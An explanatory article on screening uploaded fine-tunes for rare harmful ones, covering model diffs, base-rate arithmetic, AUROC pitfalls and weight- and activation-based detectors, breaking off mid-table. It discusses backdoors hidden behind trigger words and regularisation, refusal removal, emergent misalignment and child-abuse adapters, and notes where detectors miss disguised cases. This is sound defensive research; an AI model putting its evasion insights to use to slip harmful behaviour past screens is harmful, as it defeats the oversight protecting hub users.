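# Screening many fine-tuned models for rare harmful ones: thresholds, alert volume and escalation

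## Who screens fine-tunes, and what they can see

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on new data so that it does one job better or works in a different style. The starting model is called the base model, and the result is a fine-tune. A law firm might fine-tune a language model on its own contracts, and a hobbyist might fine-tune an image generator on drawings of one cartoon character. Nearly all fine-tuning is harmless, but some people use it to strip out a model's safety training or to teach it something illegal, and others damage a model's safety without meaning to. Companies that sell fine-tuning and websites that host the results therefore need to find a few harmful models among thousands, often with no outward sign of which ones they are.

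*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompting every fine-tune and judging the answers does not scale to a hosting site, because the result depends on which prompts the tester thought of and the work grows with every upload. A first pass that needs less computation is to compare each fine-tune with its base model, score the difference, and run the prompt tests only on the fine-tunes with the highest scores.

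### Adapters and model diffs

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Fine-tuning can change all of them, but a popular shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the base model unchanged and learns a small correction to it, called an adapter. For a table of weights W with d_out rows and d_in columns, LoRA trains two thin tables, B (d_out rows, r columns) and A (r rows, d_in columns), where r, the rank, is small. The fine-tuned model then uses W + BA in place of W. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, surveyed 63,288 adapters for image generators and found a rank of 16 in 47% of those whose rank could be read. At that rank, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

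The file that holds B and A for each adjusted layer is called an adapter. It is usually a few megabytes, and anyone with the base model can load the adapter on top of it to get the fine-tune.

A model diff compares a fine-tune with its base model, and there are several places to make the comparison. One is the weights, where the base model's values are subtracted from the fine-tune's. An adapter needs no subtraction because BA is already the difference. Africa and colleagues reduce each BA to the direction in which it most strongly pushes the layer's output, then give those directions to a simple classifier. They never run the model, so the method needs no graphics processors.

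Raw weights also reflect training choices, such as the rank or the learning rate, that have little to do with harm. This is one reason to compare activations instead, which are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. The screener gives the same inputs to the base model and the fine-tune and looks at how the activations shift. Suriyakumar and colleagues, at MIT, Boston University and the child-protection organisation Thorn, use random noise as the input. They run an image generator with the adapter attached, average the activations at chosen layers, and stop before the model produces an image. Running the model takes more compute than reading the weights from a file.

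For language models, a screener can also compare outputs. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The screener can feed the same text to both models and measure how much these probabilities differ, without having either model write an answer. Output probabilities are closest to what users will see, but they depend heavily on the chosen texts. If a fine-tune behaves differently only on inputs that nobody tried, the measured difference will be small. Activations share this weakness to some degree.

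The screener needs the right base model for any comparison. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, the descriptions gave the base model's family for 98% of the adapters, but a family contains many versions. If the screener subtracts the wrong version, the diff will be full of changes that the uploader never made.

### The provider

A provider is a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own machines and serves the models to them. The customer sends in a file of training examples. The weights usually stay on the provider's servers, and the customer only sends prompts and gets answers back.

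The company is well placed to screen fine-tunes. It can read the examples before it trains on them, and it can test the fine-tune before release, as some providers already do. If it finds a problem later, it can withdraw the model, and then nobody has it. The main gap is that a reviewer can find nothing objectionable in the training examples and the resulting model can still behave badly, so even a provider can benefit from checking the finished weights.

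OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, the best known of this kind, on a timetable given on its deprecations page. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. A customer's post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes the notice as "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform".

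Existing fine-tunes will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which will be soon for many of them. The page lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both, and fine-tunes of those models stop on the same schedule. A provider can therefore switch off every fine-tune of a model on a date it chooses.

Other companies still offer fine-tuning as a service. Hugging Face's spring report on open models (2026) mentions Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the American company Thinking Machines that offers only open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. If a service like this gives the customer the finished weights, it still sees the training data but can no longer shut the model off, which puts it somewhere between a provider and a hub.

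### The hub

A hub is a website where people upload models that they trained somewhere else. Hugging Face is the main one for language models and also hosts many other kinds, and CivitAI is a large one for image models. The hub gets the weights and whatever the uploader chose to write about them. Suriyakumar and colleagues assume an auditor in this position, who has the base model and the adapter but no training data or outputs.

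Africa and colleagues collected titles, tags and descriptions for their 63,288 adapters, along with the technical records inside the files. The quality of this information depended mostly on which program the uploader had used for training. One popular program, used for 21% of the adapters, records the settings, image data and captions in detail. Another, used for 45%, records little more than the base model, a step count and one trigger word. Two nearly identical adapters can therefore come with very different amounts of information. The uploader also controls all of this information, so someone with something to hide can write a false description or none.

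Disclosure has also worsened among the most used models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Unlike a provider, a hub also cannot cut off access to a harmful model it has missed. It can take down the page, but it cannot reach copies that people have already downloaded, and a file of a few megabytes is easy to pass around. Most of the value of screening therefore comes before publication, when the hub knows least about the model. A hub also judges uploads one at a time, whereas users combine adapters and merge models. The method of Suriyakumar and colleagues does not cover harm that arises from such combinations, and neither does any other screen of single uploads.

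### How many there are

Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million public models in 2025, according to its spring report. Its mid-year report, as summarised in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), counted 2.96 million, up from 2.43 million seven months earlier, a net gain of about 2,500 a day. The live counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page has since passed 3.19 million.

Many of those are not fine-tunes, so 2,500 a day overestimates a hub's fine-tune intake. Constellation Research quotes the mid-year report as counting 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones each day from January through July 2026. Not all derived models are fine-tunes either. The AI Wire's summary mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and conversion involves no new training. A hub still has to screen conversions,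 because a converted copy of a harmful fine-tune is just as harmful as the original.

Image adapters arrive even faster. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a CivitAI report of hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs trained in one month, or several thousand a day. Human effort may not limit these numbers for much longer. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face (models, datasets and applications together), according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news story on Hugging Face's autumn report.

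Most uploads are rarely downloaded. In the mid-year figures, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Screening only the popular models would be a sensible use of money for some harms, but it fails badly for an adapter made to produce abuse images of one particular child, because even a handful of downloads does serious damage.

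### What counts as harmful

For screening purposes, a fine-tune is harmful if it has a behaviour or capability that the screener's policy forbids, whether or not its maker intended it. Policies differ, so the same adapter could be acceptable on one hub and banned on another. Suriyakumar and colleagues give the example of a site that tolerates some adult content but nothing sexual involving minors.

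The most visible harmful models are those whose refusals someone has removed on purpose, and their makers often advertise this. The trending list on Hugging Face's Models page includes an "abliterated" version of a DeepSeek model (the community's term for a model with its refusals removed) and an "uncensored" Qwen image model with more than 2 million downloads. A hub that forbids such models can find many of them by their titles, but it needs a diff against the original model to find those with bland names. Abliteration usually edits the weights directly, without further training, but a diff detects such edits as well as it detects training.

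A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a fine-tune shows only when a certain word or phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt. An odd trigger word is weak evidence of a backdoor, because hobbyists routinely use one to call up a particular face or character. Among 13,224 adapters with detailed training records, Africa and colleagues found a rare trigger word in 12.4%. Only 22 adapters combined one with regularisation, extra training that can keep a model's ordinary behaviour looking innocent. That count includes only adapters whose creators left the evidence in the file, and it misses newer attacks that use everyday words as triggers, so we can infer very little from it about how common backdoors are.

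Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security holes, can make it give hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It complicates screening because the person who made the fine-tune may not know it has happened.

Some image adapters specialise in illegal material, especially child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The US clearinghouse for CSAM reports received 67,000 reports about AI-generated material in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues. Screeners cannot test these adapters' outputs, because in the United States and some other jurisdictions even a failed attempt to generate CSAM is unlawful. They therefore have to rely much more on the diff.

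The last kind comes from honest customers. A customer trains a model on ordinary business data, and the training weakens the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The customer's description is accurate and the data is clean, but the fine-tuned model will now answer questions that the base model refused.

### Scores, thresholds and alerts

A screen reduces each model diff to a single risk score, with higher scores meaning more suspect. The screener picks a threshold and flags every fine-tune that scores at or above it. Each flagged fine-tune is an alert, which is a reason to examine the model more closely, usually with a slower and more expensive check. Many alerts will be false alarms.

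Suppose, purely for illustration, that a screener receives 10,000 fine-tunes and that 20 of them are harmful. At the pace of new Qwen derivatives that is about seven weeks of uploads. Each of the 10,000 ends up in one of four places:

| | The fine-tune is harmful | The fine-tune is benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Score at or above the threshold** | True positive: a correct alert | False positive: a false alarm |
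| **Score below the threshold** | False negative: a miss | True negative: correctly left alone |

Recall is the share of harmful fine-tunes that land in the top row, and precision is the share of the top row that is harmful. No threshold separates the two groups perfectly because their scores overlap: some benign fine-tunes change a model a great deal, and some harmful ones hardly change it. Lowering the threshold moves fine-tunes from the bottom row to the top, and most of those will usually be benign because so few of the 10,000 are harmful.

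## Precision, recall and alert volume when harmful fine-tunes are rare

Because benign fine-tunes far outnumber harmful ones, most of a screen's alerts can be false even if it flags only a very small share of the benign ones. The proportion of false alerts depends on recall (R), also called the true positive rate or detection rate; prevalence (π), the share of screened fine-tunes that are harmful; and the false positive rate (F), the share of benign fine-tunes that the screen flags.

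Each threshold gives one pair of R and F values, called its operating point. Lowering the threshold can raise both values and never reduces either. Precision depends on π as well as on R and F, so the same detector at the same threshold can have high precision on one collection of fine-tunes and low precision on another.

### From rates to alerts

Suppose N fine-tunes arrive. Of these, πN are harmful, and the screen flags a share R of them, which gives πRN correct alerts. The other (1 − π)N are benign, and the screen flags a share F of them, which gives (1 − π)FN false alarms. Adding the two gives the alert volume:

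alerts = N(πR + (1 − π)F)

Precision is the number of correct alerts divided by this total. N cancels:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

It is often easier to work with odds, meaning the number of harmful fine-tunes for each benign one. Dividing the correct alerts by the false alarms gives:

odds after a flag = odds before × R/F

Before screening, the odds that a fine-tune is harmful are π/(1 − π). A flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, R/F, which is how many times as likely the screen is to flag a harmful fine-tune as a benign one.

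*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports a recall of 56.2% at a false positive rate of 1% for an AI agent that investigates fine-tunes. If we take those rates as plausible for the running example of 10,000 fine-tunes with 20 harmful ones, the screen flags about 11 harmful fine-tunes (20 × 0.562) and about 100 benign ones (9,980 × 0.01). That makes about 111 alerts with a precision of about 10%, so about 90% of alerts are false even though the screen flags only 1% of benign fine-tunes.

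The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before the screen, there is one harmful fine-tune for every 499 benign ones. A flag multiplies the odds by 56.2, so among flagged models there is one harmful fine-tune for about every nine benign ones.

The 10% precision figure is rough because it assumes a 1% false positive rate, which corresponds to just one of the 100 audits Egler and colleagues ran on five benign fine-tunes. If the true rate were 3%, precision would be under 4%.

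Precision reaches 50% when correct alerts and false alarms are equal in number. At the same recall, this requires F = 0.562 × 20/9,980, or about 0.11%, which is nine times lower and would produce about 11 false alarms instead of 100. Improving recall raises precision much less. A screen that caught all 20 harmful fine-tunes at F = 1% would still have a precision of only 17%, because R cannot exceed 1 and so the multiplier cannot exceed 100.

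A high share of benign models among the unflagged fine-tunes is also weak evidence that the screen works, because harmful fine-tunes are rare to begin with. After the screen above, about 99.9% of the unflagged fine-tunes are benign, but 99.8% of all the fine-tunes were benign before screening, and the screen missed nine of the 20 harmful ones.

### What changes as harm gets rarer

The table keeps R at 56.2% and F at 1% and changes only the prevalence. Fractions are averages over many batches of 10,000.

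| Prevalence | Harmful fine-tunes | Harmful flagged | Benign flagged | Alerts | Precision | F needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 56 | 99 | 155 | 36% | 0.57% |
| 1 in 500 | 20 | 11 | 100 | 111 | 10% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.56 | 100 | 101 | 0.56% | 0.0056% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.056 | 100 | 100 | 0.056% | 0.00056% |

In the bottom row, reviewers would work through nearly 1,800 alerts for each harmful fine-tune they found. The total number of alerts hardly changes as prevalence falls, because alert volume is roughly N × F once harm is rare. The screener can therefore plan the workload without knowing the prevalence. But the alert count gives almost no information about prevalence. A batch at 1 in 500 produces about ten more alerts than a batch at 1 in 10,000, and a count of 100 will often vary by ten through chance alone.

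Holding R and F fixed is an approximation, though each describes only one group, harmful or benign, so changing the proportions of the two groups shouldn't affect either rate. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested this in finance, where they had an official record of which detections were real. Their detector looked for economic announcements in the price of stock-index futures, and they ran it on three sets of candidate dates. Precision was 100% on the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, all of which had a real announcement. It was 91% on the first Friday of each month, when 82% of the dates had one, and 18.3% on a run of ordinary business days, when 10.5% had one. Averaging the first two results would give an estimate of 95.5% for the business days, while the formula gives 17.7%.

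The formula did well partly because Huang and colleagues gave it the recall they had measured on each set of dates. By their counts, the detector caught 90% of the real announcements on the Federal Reserve's dates but only about two thirds on the other two sets. So recall can also change when harmful cases are harder to spot in one place than in another. A screener who tested on crude attacks and then faces subtle ones will have a lower R than expected, and one with unusual but honest customers may have a higher F.

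### The argument in intrusion detection

Computer security faced this problem in the 1990s with software that monitors networks for break-ins. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. The prevalence is then 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches everything needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate but 70% recall, 58% of alarms are real. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, only about 2% are real, even with perfect recall.

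Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful an intrusion detection system can be. He also argued that when precision is low, security officers learn to ignore the alarms, even when there are few enough to check. His traffic figures were assumptions, and he called for measurements to replace them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had written about people's neglect of base rates in 1973, and Axelsson used Bayes' theorem to work out what base rates meant for intrusion detection. He published a journal version of the paper in 2000.

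The running example has a prevalence 100 times higher than Axelsson's, so fine-tune screening can tolerate a false positive rate about 100 times higher for the same precision. But screening is harder in another way, because each fine-tune gets only one score, while a detector has ten chances to catch an intrusion that touches ten records.

### Why accuracy and AUROC hide the problem

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. In the running example, a screen that never flags anything correctly classifies 9,980 of 10,000 fine-tunes, an accuracy of 99.8%. That is higher than the 98.9% accuracy of the screen that catches 11 harmful fine-tunes.

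Many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful fine-tune scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half, so it does not depend on how rare harmful fine-tunes are. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

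AUROC also gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, but a screener can use only a small part of that range. If reviewers can handle 200 false alarms from the 10,000 fine-tunes, F has to stay at or below about 2%. The range from 0% to 2% contributes at most 0.02 to the AUROC, so a detector could catch no harmful fine-tunes in that range and still have an AUROC of 0.98.

Something close to this appears in the results of Egler and colleagues, who gave their agent different sets of tools. Three of the sets could read training examples, question both models and run a harmful-request test that the agent could tailor to a suspected attack:

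| Tools | AUROC | Recall at F = 0% | Recall at F = 1% | Recall at F = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shared tools only | 0.865 | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Shared tools and summaries of the training data | 0.811 | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| Shared tools, summaries and the ability to run code | 0.811 | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The two larger sets have the same AUROC, but at a 1% false positive rate one catches more than 13 times as many attacks as the other. In the running example, the weaker one would find about one harmful fine-tune among 101 alerts. The set with the best AUROC ranks second at a 1% false positive rate and first at 0%. Each row is based on only 100 benign audits, so one or two that happened to score high could account for much of the gap between the two larger sets, and I wouldn't pick tools on this evidence. Still, AUROC alone can't be used to tell whether such a gap exists.

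### Two detectors that swap places

Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, found the same problem in detectors of AI-generated images. Their main test set had 1,000 real faces and 1,000 generated ones. They compared a single detector with an ensemble, which combines the scores of several detectors, at the same nominal threshold of 0.5. The single detector and the originally deployed ensemble were both 94.7% accurate, but the ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times higher. If only 1% of images were fake, 57% of the single detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's.

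Once refitted on the test domain, the ensemble moved clearly ahead on the usual measures. The recall and false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and accuracy.

| | Single detector | Refitted ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.9961 | 0.9985 |
| Accuracy, half of images fake | 94.7% | 98.05% |
| Recall | 90.1% | 98.1% |
| False positive rate | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Precision, 1 in 1,000 images fake | 11.4% | 4.7% |

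The refitted ensemble catches a larger share of fakes than the single detector, but it also wrongly flags a larger share of real images. When fewer than about 14% of the images are fake, the extra false alarms outnumber the extra catches, so the single detector is more accurate. If the two screened fine-tunes with the same error rates, the ensemble would flag all or nearly all of the 20 harmful ones in the running example, along with 200 benign ones. The single detector would flag 18 harmful and 70 benign ones. Whether the extra catches justify 130 more false alarms depends on how much harm a missed fine-tune could do and how much work it takes to review a false alarm.

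This shows only that the single detector is more precise at the threshold they chose, not that it is better overall. Raising the ensemble's threshold would cut its false alarms, and since its AUROC is higher, it might have higher recall at every false positive rate. A fair comparison would measure both detectors' recall at the same F. Singh and colleagues also found late that the real and generated images in the test set had been compressed differently, and that the file headers alone could separate them. All the scores may therefore be too high, though the arithmetic behind the reversal still holds.

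### Measures that do not hide it

Recall at a stated low false positive rate is the most useful single metric, provided the screener could handle the false alarms at that rate. The false positive rate sets the false alarm workload, and recall is the share of harmful fine-tunes the screen catches at that workload. The screener can put both numbers into the formulas with any prevalence.

A precision-recall curve shows the trade-off more directly, by plotting precision against recall as the threshold moves. It is useful only if it reflects a realistic prevalence. On the half-fake test set, the originally deployed ensemble has an average precision (a summary of the curve) of 0.99, but 87% of its alerts would be wrong at a prevalence of 1%. A tester with few harmful examples can correct for this by calculating precision from R and F at the expected prevalence.

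*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that watch AI agents for signs of coming misconduct, reports precision at an assumed prevalence of 8%. In its example, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would be correct in only 44% of its alerts. Among the models tested, Gemma3-27B had one of the lower miss rates, 13.9%, and a precision of 34.9%.

We can use the odds form to convert a precision measured at one prevalence to the precision at another. Going from a prevalence of 8% to the running example's 0.2% divides the starting odds by about 43, so a precision of 34.9% falls to about 1.2%.

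### How common harmful fine-tunes are

The best public counts cover language models with their refusals removed, partly because the people who make these models label them. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face with dozens of keywords, looked through the uploads of 15 prolific producers, and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 candidates. It kept 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026: 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

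Earlier counts are similar. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) analysed 8,608 repositories, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) identified about 11,000 models with a graph-based classifier. I assume these overlap heavily, so adding them up would be a mistake.

The 12,182 uncensored model repositories that 10a Labs counted are about 0.6%, or 1 in 160, of the more than 2 million public models that Hugging Face reported for 2025. The share among fine-tunes is higher, because many of those 2 million models are not fine-tunes. We can make a better estimate for one model family, Alibaba's Qwen. Percentages from 10a Labs imply that roughly 3,700 of the uncensored repositories derive from Qwen models. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 figure of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, so the uncensored share is near 2.5%, or 1 in 40. The true share was probably a little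 higher, because the Qwen total includes five more months of uploads than the 10a Labs count.

These percentages could be too high or too low. A keyword search misses uncensored models with bland names, and 10a Labs did not measure how often GPT-5 misclassified repositories. An "uncensored" label also doesn't prove how a model will behave. In Sokhansanj's tests of 20 modified models, average compliance with unsafe requests was 74.1%, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

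Prevalence also depends on whether we count repositories or distinct models, because each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average. If the 20 harmful fine-tunes in the running example were copies of four originals, a screen would tend to catch or miss them in groups, so recall would tend to change in large steps.

A prevalence around 1 in 100 looks realistic for a hub that bans uncensored models. But a title search finds most of the models in these counts. The ones it misses could be far rarer, and a keyword search can't measure how common they are. A hub that allows uncensored models and looks only for, say, hidden backdoors also needs a different number. None of these counts applies to a provider, because its customers don't advertise what they are doing. A screener can estimate its own prevalence by testing a random sample of fine-tunes.

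The closest thing to a count of backdoored fine-tunes comes from Africa and colleagues, who found a backdoor-like training recipe in 22 of 13,224 image adapters. That is 0.17%, which is close to the running example's 0.2% only by coincidence. All 22 adapters could be harmless, because the same recipe is a standard way to teach an image model one person's face or one particular dog. The recipe's regularisation stops the model from making every other face or dog look like that one.

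The true rate of harmful fine-tunes could also be higher than 0.17%. The search misses backdoors with everyday trigger words or missing records, and an adapter can openly produce illegal images without a backdoor.

Prevalence can also change quickly. In November 2025, a free tool called Heretic made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original uncensored models a month before Heretic and about 338 a month afterwards. If harmful uploads in the running example rose by the same factor while benign uploads stayed the same, precision would increase from 10% to about 30% with no change to the detector. Missed harmful models would also rise, from about 9 to about 33 per batch.

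## Turning a model diff into a risk score

A model diff can contain millions of numbers, but screening requires a single score for each fine-tune. Most methods first reduce the diff to a list of features, then use a simple classifier, trained on fine-tunes known to be harmful or harmless, to turn those features into a score. The score can reflect only the changes that the features capture, and the training examples limit which of those changes the classifier can identify as harmful.

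Methods that read weights usually begin by splitting the change into simpler pieces. Fine-tuning adds some table ΔW to each table of weights that it alters, and for an adapter ΔW is the product BA. A standard tool called singular value decomposition writes ΔW as a sum of r terms, from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

For each term, when the layer's input points in the direction v, the fine-tune shifts the layer's output in the direction u, and the singular value σ sets the size of the shift. Together, the singular values describe how large and how concentrated the change is, and the directions u describe what it adds to the output.

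### Scores from the size and shape of the change

A backdoor ties one behaviour to one trigger. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reasoned that training such a simple rule into an adapter should put more of the change into one strong term than ordinary training does. They read four tables in one late layer of a language model, the query, key, value and output tables of its attention block (the part that moves information between tokens). For each table they compute five statistics:

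- σ₁, the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), which measures the overall size of the change
- E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ), the strongest term's share of the total
- H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is each singular value's share of the total. This is the entropy, and it is low when a few terms dominate.
- K, the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

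For example, one rank-4 change might have singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1, and another might have four singular values of 2.5, so that both sets add up to 10. The first change has E = 0.70 and H = 0.94, and the second has E = 0.25 and H = 1.39. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected a backdoor to produce a pattern like the first.

Five statistics from each of four tables give 20 numbers per adapter. Logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. This takes little computation because the singular values of a huge table can be calculated from a core of only r by r numbers, without running the model.

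For each of three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B), Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained 400 benign adapters, 50 on each of eight public datasets, and 100 backdoored ones. Half of the backdoors responded to a rare string and half to an ordinary-looking phrase, and the poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data. They fitted the classifier on 80% of these adapters and used the other 20% to place the threshold in the gap between the benign and backdoored scores. The classifier then correctly classified all 300 adapters in a new test set, which had 50 benign and 50 backdoored adapters per model.

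That result looks nearly perfect, but the test was easy in several ways. The new benign adapters came from four of the same eight datasets. None involved code or classification, although the paper's abstract lists both. The new backdoors used the same two triggers as the old ones. And 50 benign adapters are too few to measure a low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of benign adapters would still make no errors on 50 of them more than a third of the time.

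Differences in adapter rank could also distort the score. All the adapters in the main test had rank 16, while the image adapters on a hub range from rank 2 or below to 128. The maximum of H for an adapter of rank r is ln r, which is 2.77 at rank 16 and 4.16 at rank 64. A harmless rank-64 adapter could therefore get a very different score simply because of its rank. A hub would have to calibrate for each common rank, or divide H by ln r and test again.

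The team also tested each statistic alone, averaging its AUROC over the four tables. The two measures of size did worst, with 0.62 to 0.65 for σ₁ and 0.57 to 0.61 for the norm. The two measures of concentration, E and H, reached 0.75 to 0.83, and kurtosis reached 0.79 to 0.98. The shape of the change was therefore more informative than its size. Each of the three models had a different best statistic, so each needs its own classifier. A hub would have to train or collect several hundred labelled adapters for every base model it covers.

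### Scores from the direction of the change

Singular values can show that a change is concentrated, but not what it is about. An adapter for drawing one cartoon cat and an adapter for drawing one real child could have identical singular values. Africa and colleagues use the direction u₁ instead.

Their argument for using u₁ starts with an idealised adapter that has learned one subject. Its change is ΔW = γwaᵀ, where a is the cue in the input that triggers the subject, w is what the adapter adds to the picture, and γ is the strength. For this adapter, u₁ points exactly along w whatever the values of γ and a, so it does not change if the uploader doubles the strength or picks a new trigger word. The Frobenius norm of ΔW is |γ| times the lengths of w and a, so it changes with the strength and does not depend on the direction of w.

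For the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method takes u₁ from 16 layers in which the text prompt steers the picture and joins them into one list of 12,480 numbers. Africa and colleagues tested this on 957 harmless adapters that they had trained on seven kinds of subject: faces, animal and plant genera, birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. They varied the training settings at random. The classifier had to name the subject from the weights, and they repeated the exercise with other features:

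| Feature taken from each layer | Numbers per adapter | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Three strongest directions u₁, u₂, u₃ | 37,440 | 0.985 |
| Strongest direction u₁ | 12,480 | 0.979 |
| Eight largest singular values | 128 | 0.959 |
| Average of ΔW | 12,480 | 0.872 |
| Frobenius norm | 16 | 0.850 |

Risk scores based on the direction of a model diff work better than scores based on its singular values, though the gap is smaller than the theory might suggest. The better reason to prefer direction is that it isn't affected by training details that don't matter for screening. Africa and colleagues could not predict an adapter's rank, learning rate or training algorithm from the direction u₁ any better than by guessing.

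The classifier also learned some irrelevant detail, including the style of the photo collection it was trained on. A bird detector trained on one collection and tested on birds from another had an AUROC of 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, compared with 0.957 when both collections were in the training set. Uploaders to a model hub each use their own pictures, so AUROC there would probably be lower than the headline figures.

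### Learning from a harmless stand-in

A supervised classifier needs examples of the adapters it should detect, but nobody can lawfully train adapters on child abuse imagery to provide them. Africa and colleagues therefore used a legal proxy, the apparent age of the people in the training images. They trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of adults, youths and children, and a classifier using u₁ distinguished the three groups with an AUROC of 0.993.

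Most uploads to a hub have nothing to do with age, and a useful age classifier should give them low-confidence predictions. On 627 harmless adapters for birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover, the classifier's average top probability was 0.367, compared with the 0.333 that a classifier with no information would give each of the three groups. None of these adapters got a top probability above 0.7, and neither did any of 100 adapters trained on people without age labels.

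Zero out of 627 is still compatible with a false positive rate of about 0.5%, or up to 50 false alarms in the running example of 10,000 fine-tunes. The larger gap is that Africa and colleagues do not report what share of the child adapters score above 0.7, so recall at this cut-off is unknown. Recall matters here because a cut-off can avoid all false alarms simply by being set too high.

The stand-in also covers only half of the harm. Hubs have many harmless adapters that draw children, for picture books or family portraits, and a good age classifier would flag those too. The screener would need a second score for sexual content and a way to combine the two, which Africa and colleagues did not test.

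Two further experiments suggest what such a classifier would miss. In the first, the team trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child pictures, from 10% to 90% child. The score for "child" rose steadily with the share of child pictures, but crossed its midpoint only when that share reached about 55%. A threshold at the midpoint would therefore miss most adapters in which children were a clear minority of the training pictures. In the second, the team hid the age behind a trigger word and added ordinary pictures to make the adapter look harmless. The AUROC fell to 0.83, from 1.00 for matching adapters that learned age openly. Guessing would give 0.5, not the 0.33 stated in the paper, which is wrong for an AUROC. Child adapters remained the easiest to recognise, at 0.96.

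A screener with no examples of harmful models, real or stand-in, could try novelty detection, which means collecting many ordinary fine-tunes and flagging whatever looks least like them. This might catch harms that nobody has thought of yet. Africa and colleagues tried two versions on the same u₁ features. One scored a new adapter by how poorly the main patterns in the ordinary pool reconstructed it, and the other by its distance from its nearest neighbour. They left one kind of subject out of the pool at a time and checked whether it stood out. Textures and scenes did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.92, but age scored 0.49, which is about chance.

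Ranking a hub's adapters by novelty would send reviewers many strange but harmless texture generators, while the harmful adapters would rank near the middle. A supervised classifier fixes this, but it can find only adapters that resemble its training examples. I expect a working screen to need several supervised scores, one for each kind of harm in its policy, with novelty as a supplement at most.

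### Activations under random noise

Suriyakumar and colleagues call their method Gaussian probing, after its bell-curve noise. An image generator removes some of the noise at each step until a picture remains. The method runs the adapted model for T steps, without a prompt, on m samples of noise that are the same for every adapter, and averages the activations H over samples and steps:

Φ = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(noise sample j)

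A linear classifier then scores Φ. The method is a model diff, although its formula does not subtract the base model's activations. With one base model and one set of noise samples, that subtraction would shift every adapter's features by the same amount and would not affect the classifier.

The compute required depends on m and T. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its successor SDXL, the team used 512 samples and 30 steps, which is 15,360 passes through the model per adapter and more than 150 million for the 10,000 fine-tunes of the running example. For FLUX.1-dev, a much larger generator, they had enough compute for only four samples, or 120 passes per adapter.

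This study stands out because it tested its method on real harmful fine-tunes. These were adapters specialised for child abuse imagery, held by authorised organisations, and the team tested them without handling the underlying material. For comparison, the team took around 1,000 safe and adult adapters from CivitAI. The classifier had to label each adapter as safe, adult or illegal.

| Image generator | Illegal-imagery adapters | Correctly identified | Safe adapters wrongly classed as illegal |
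|---|---|---|---|
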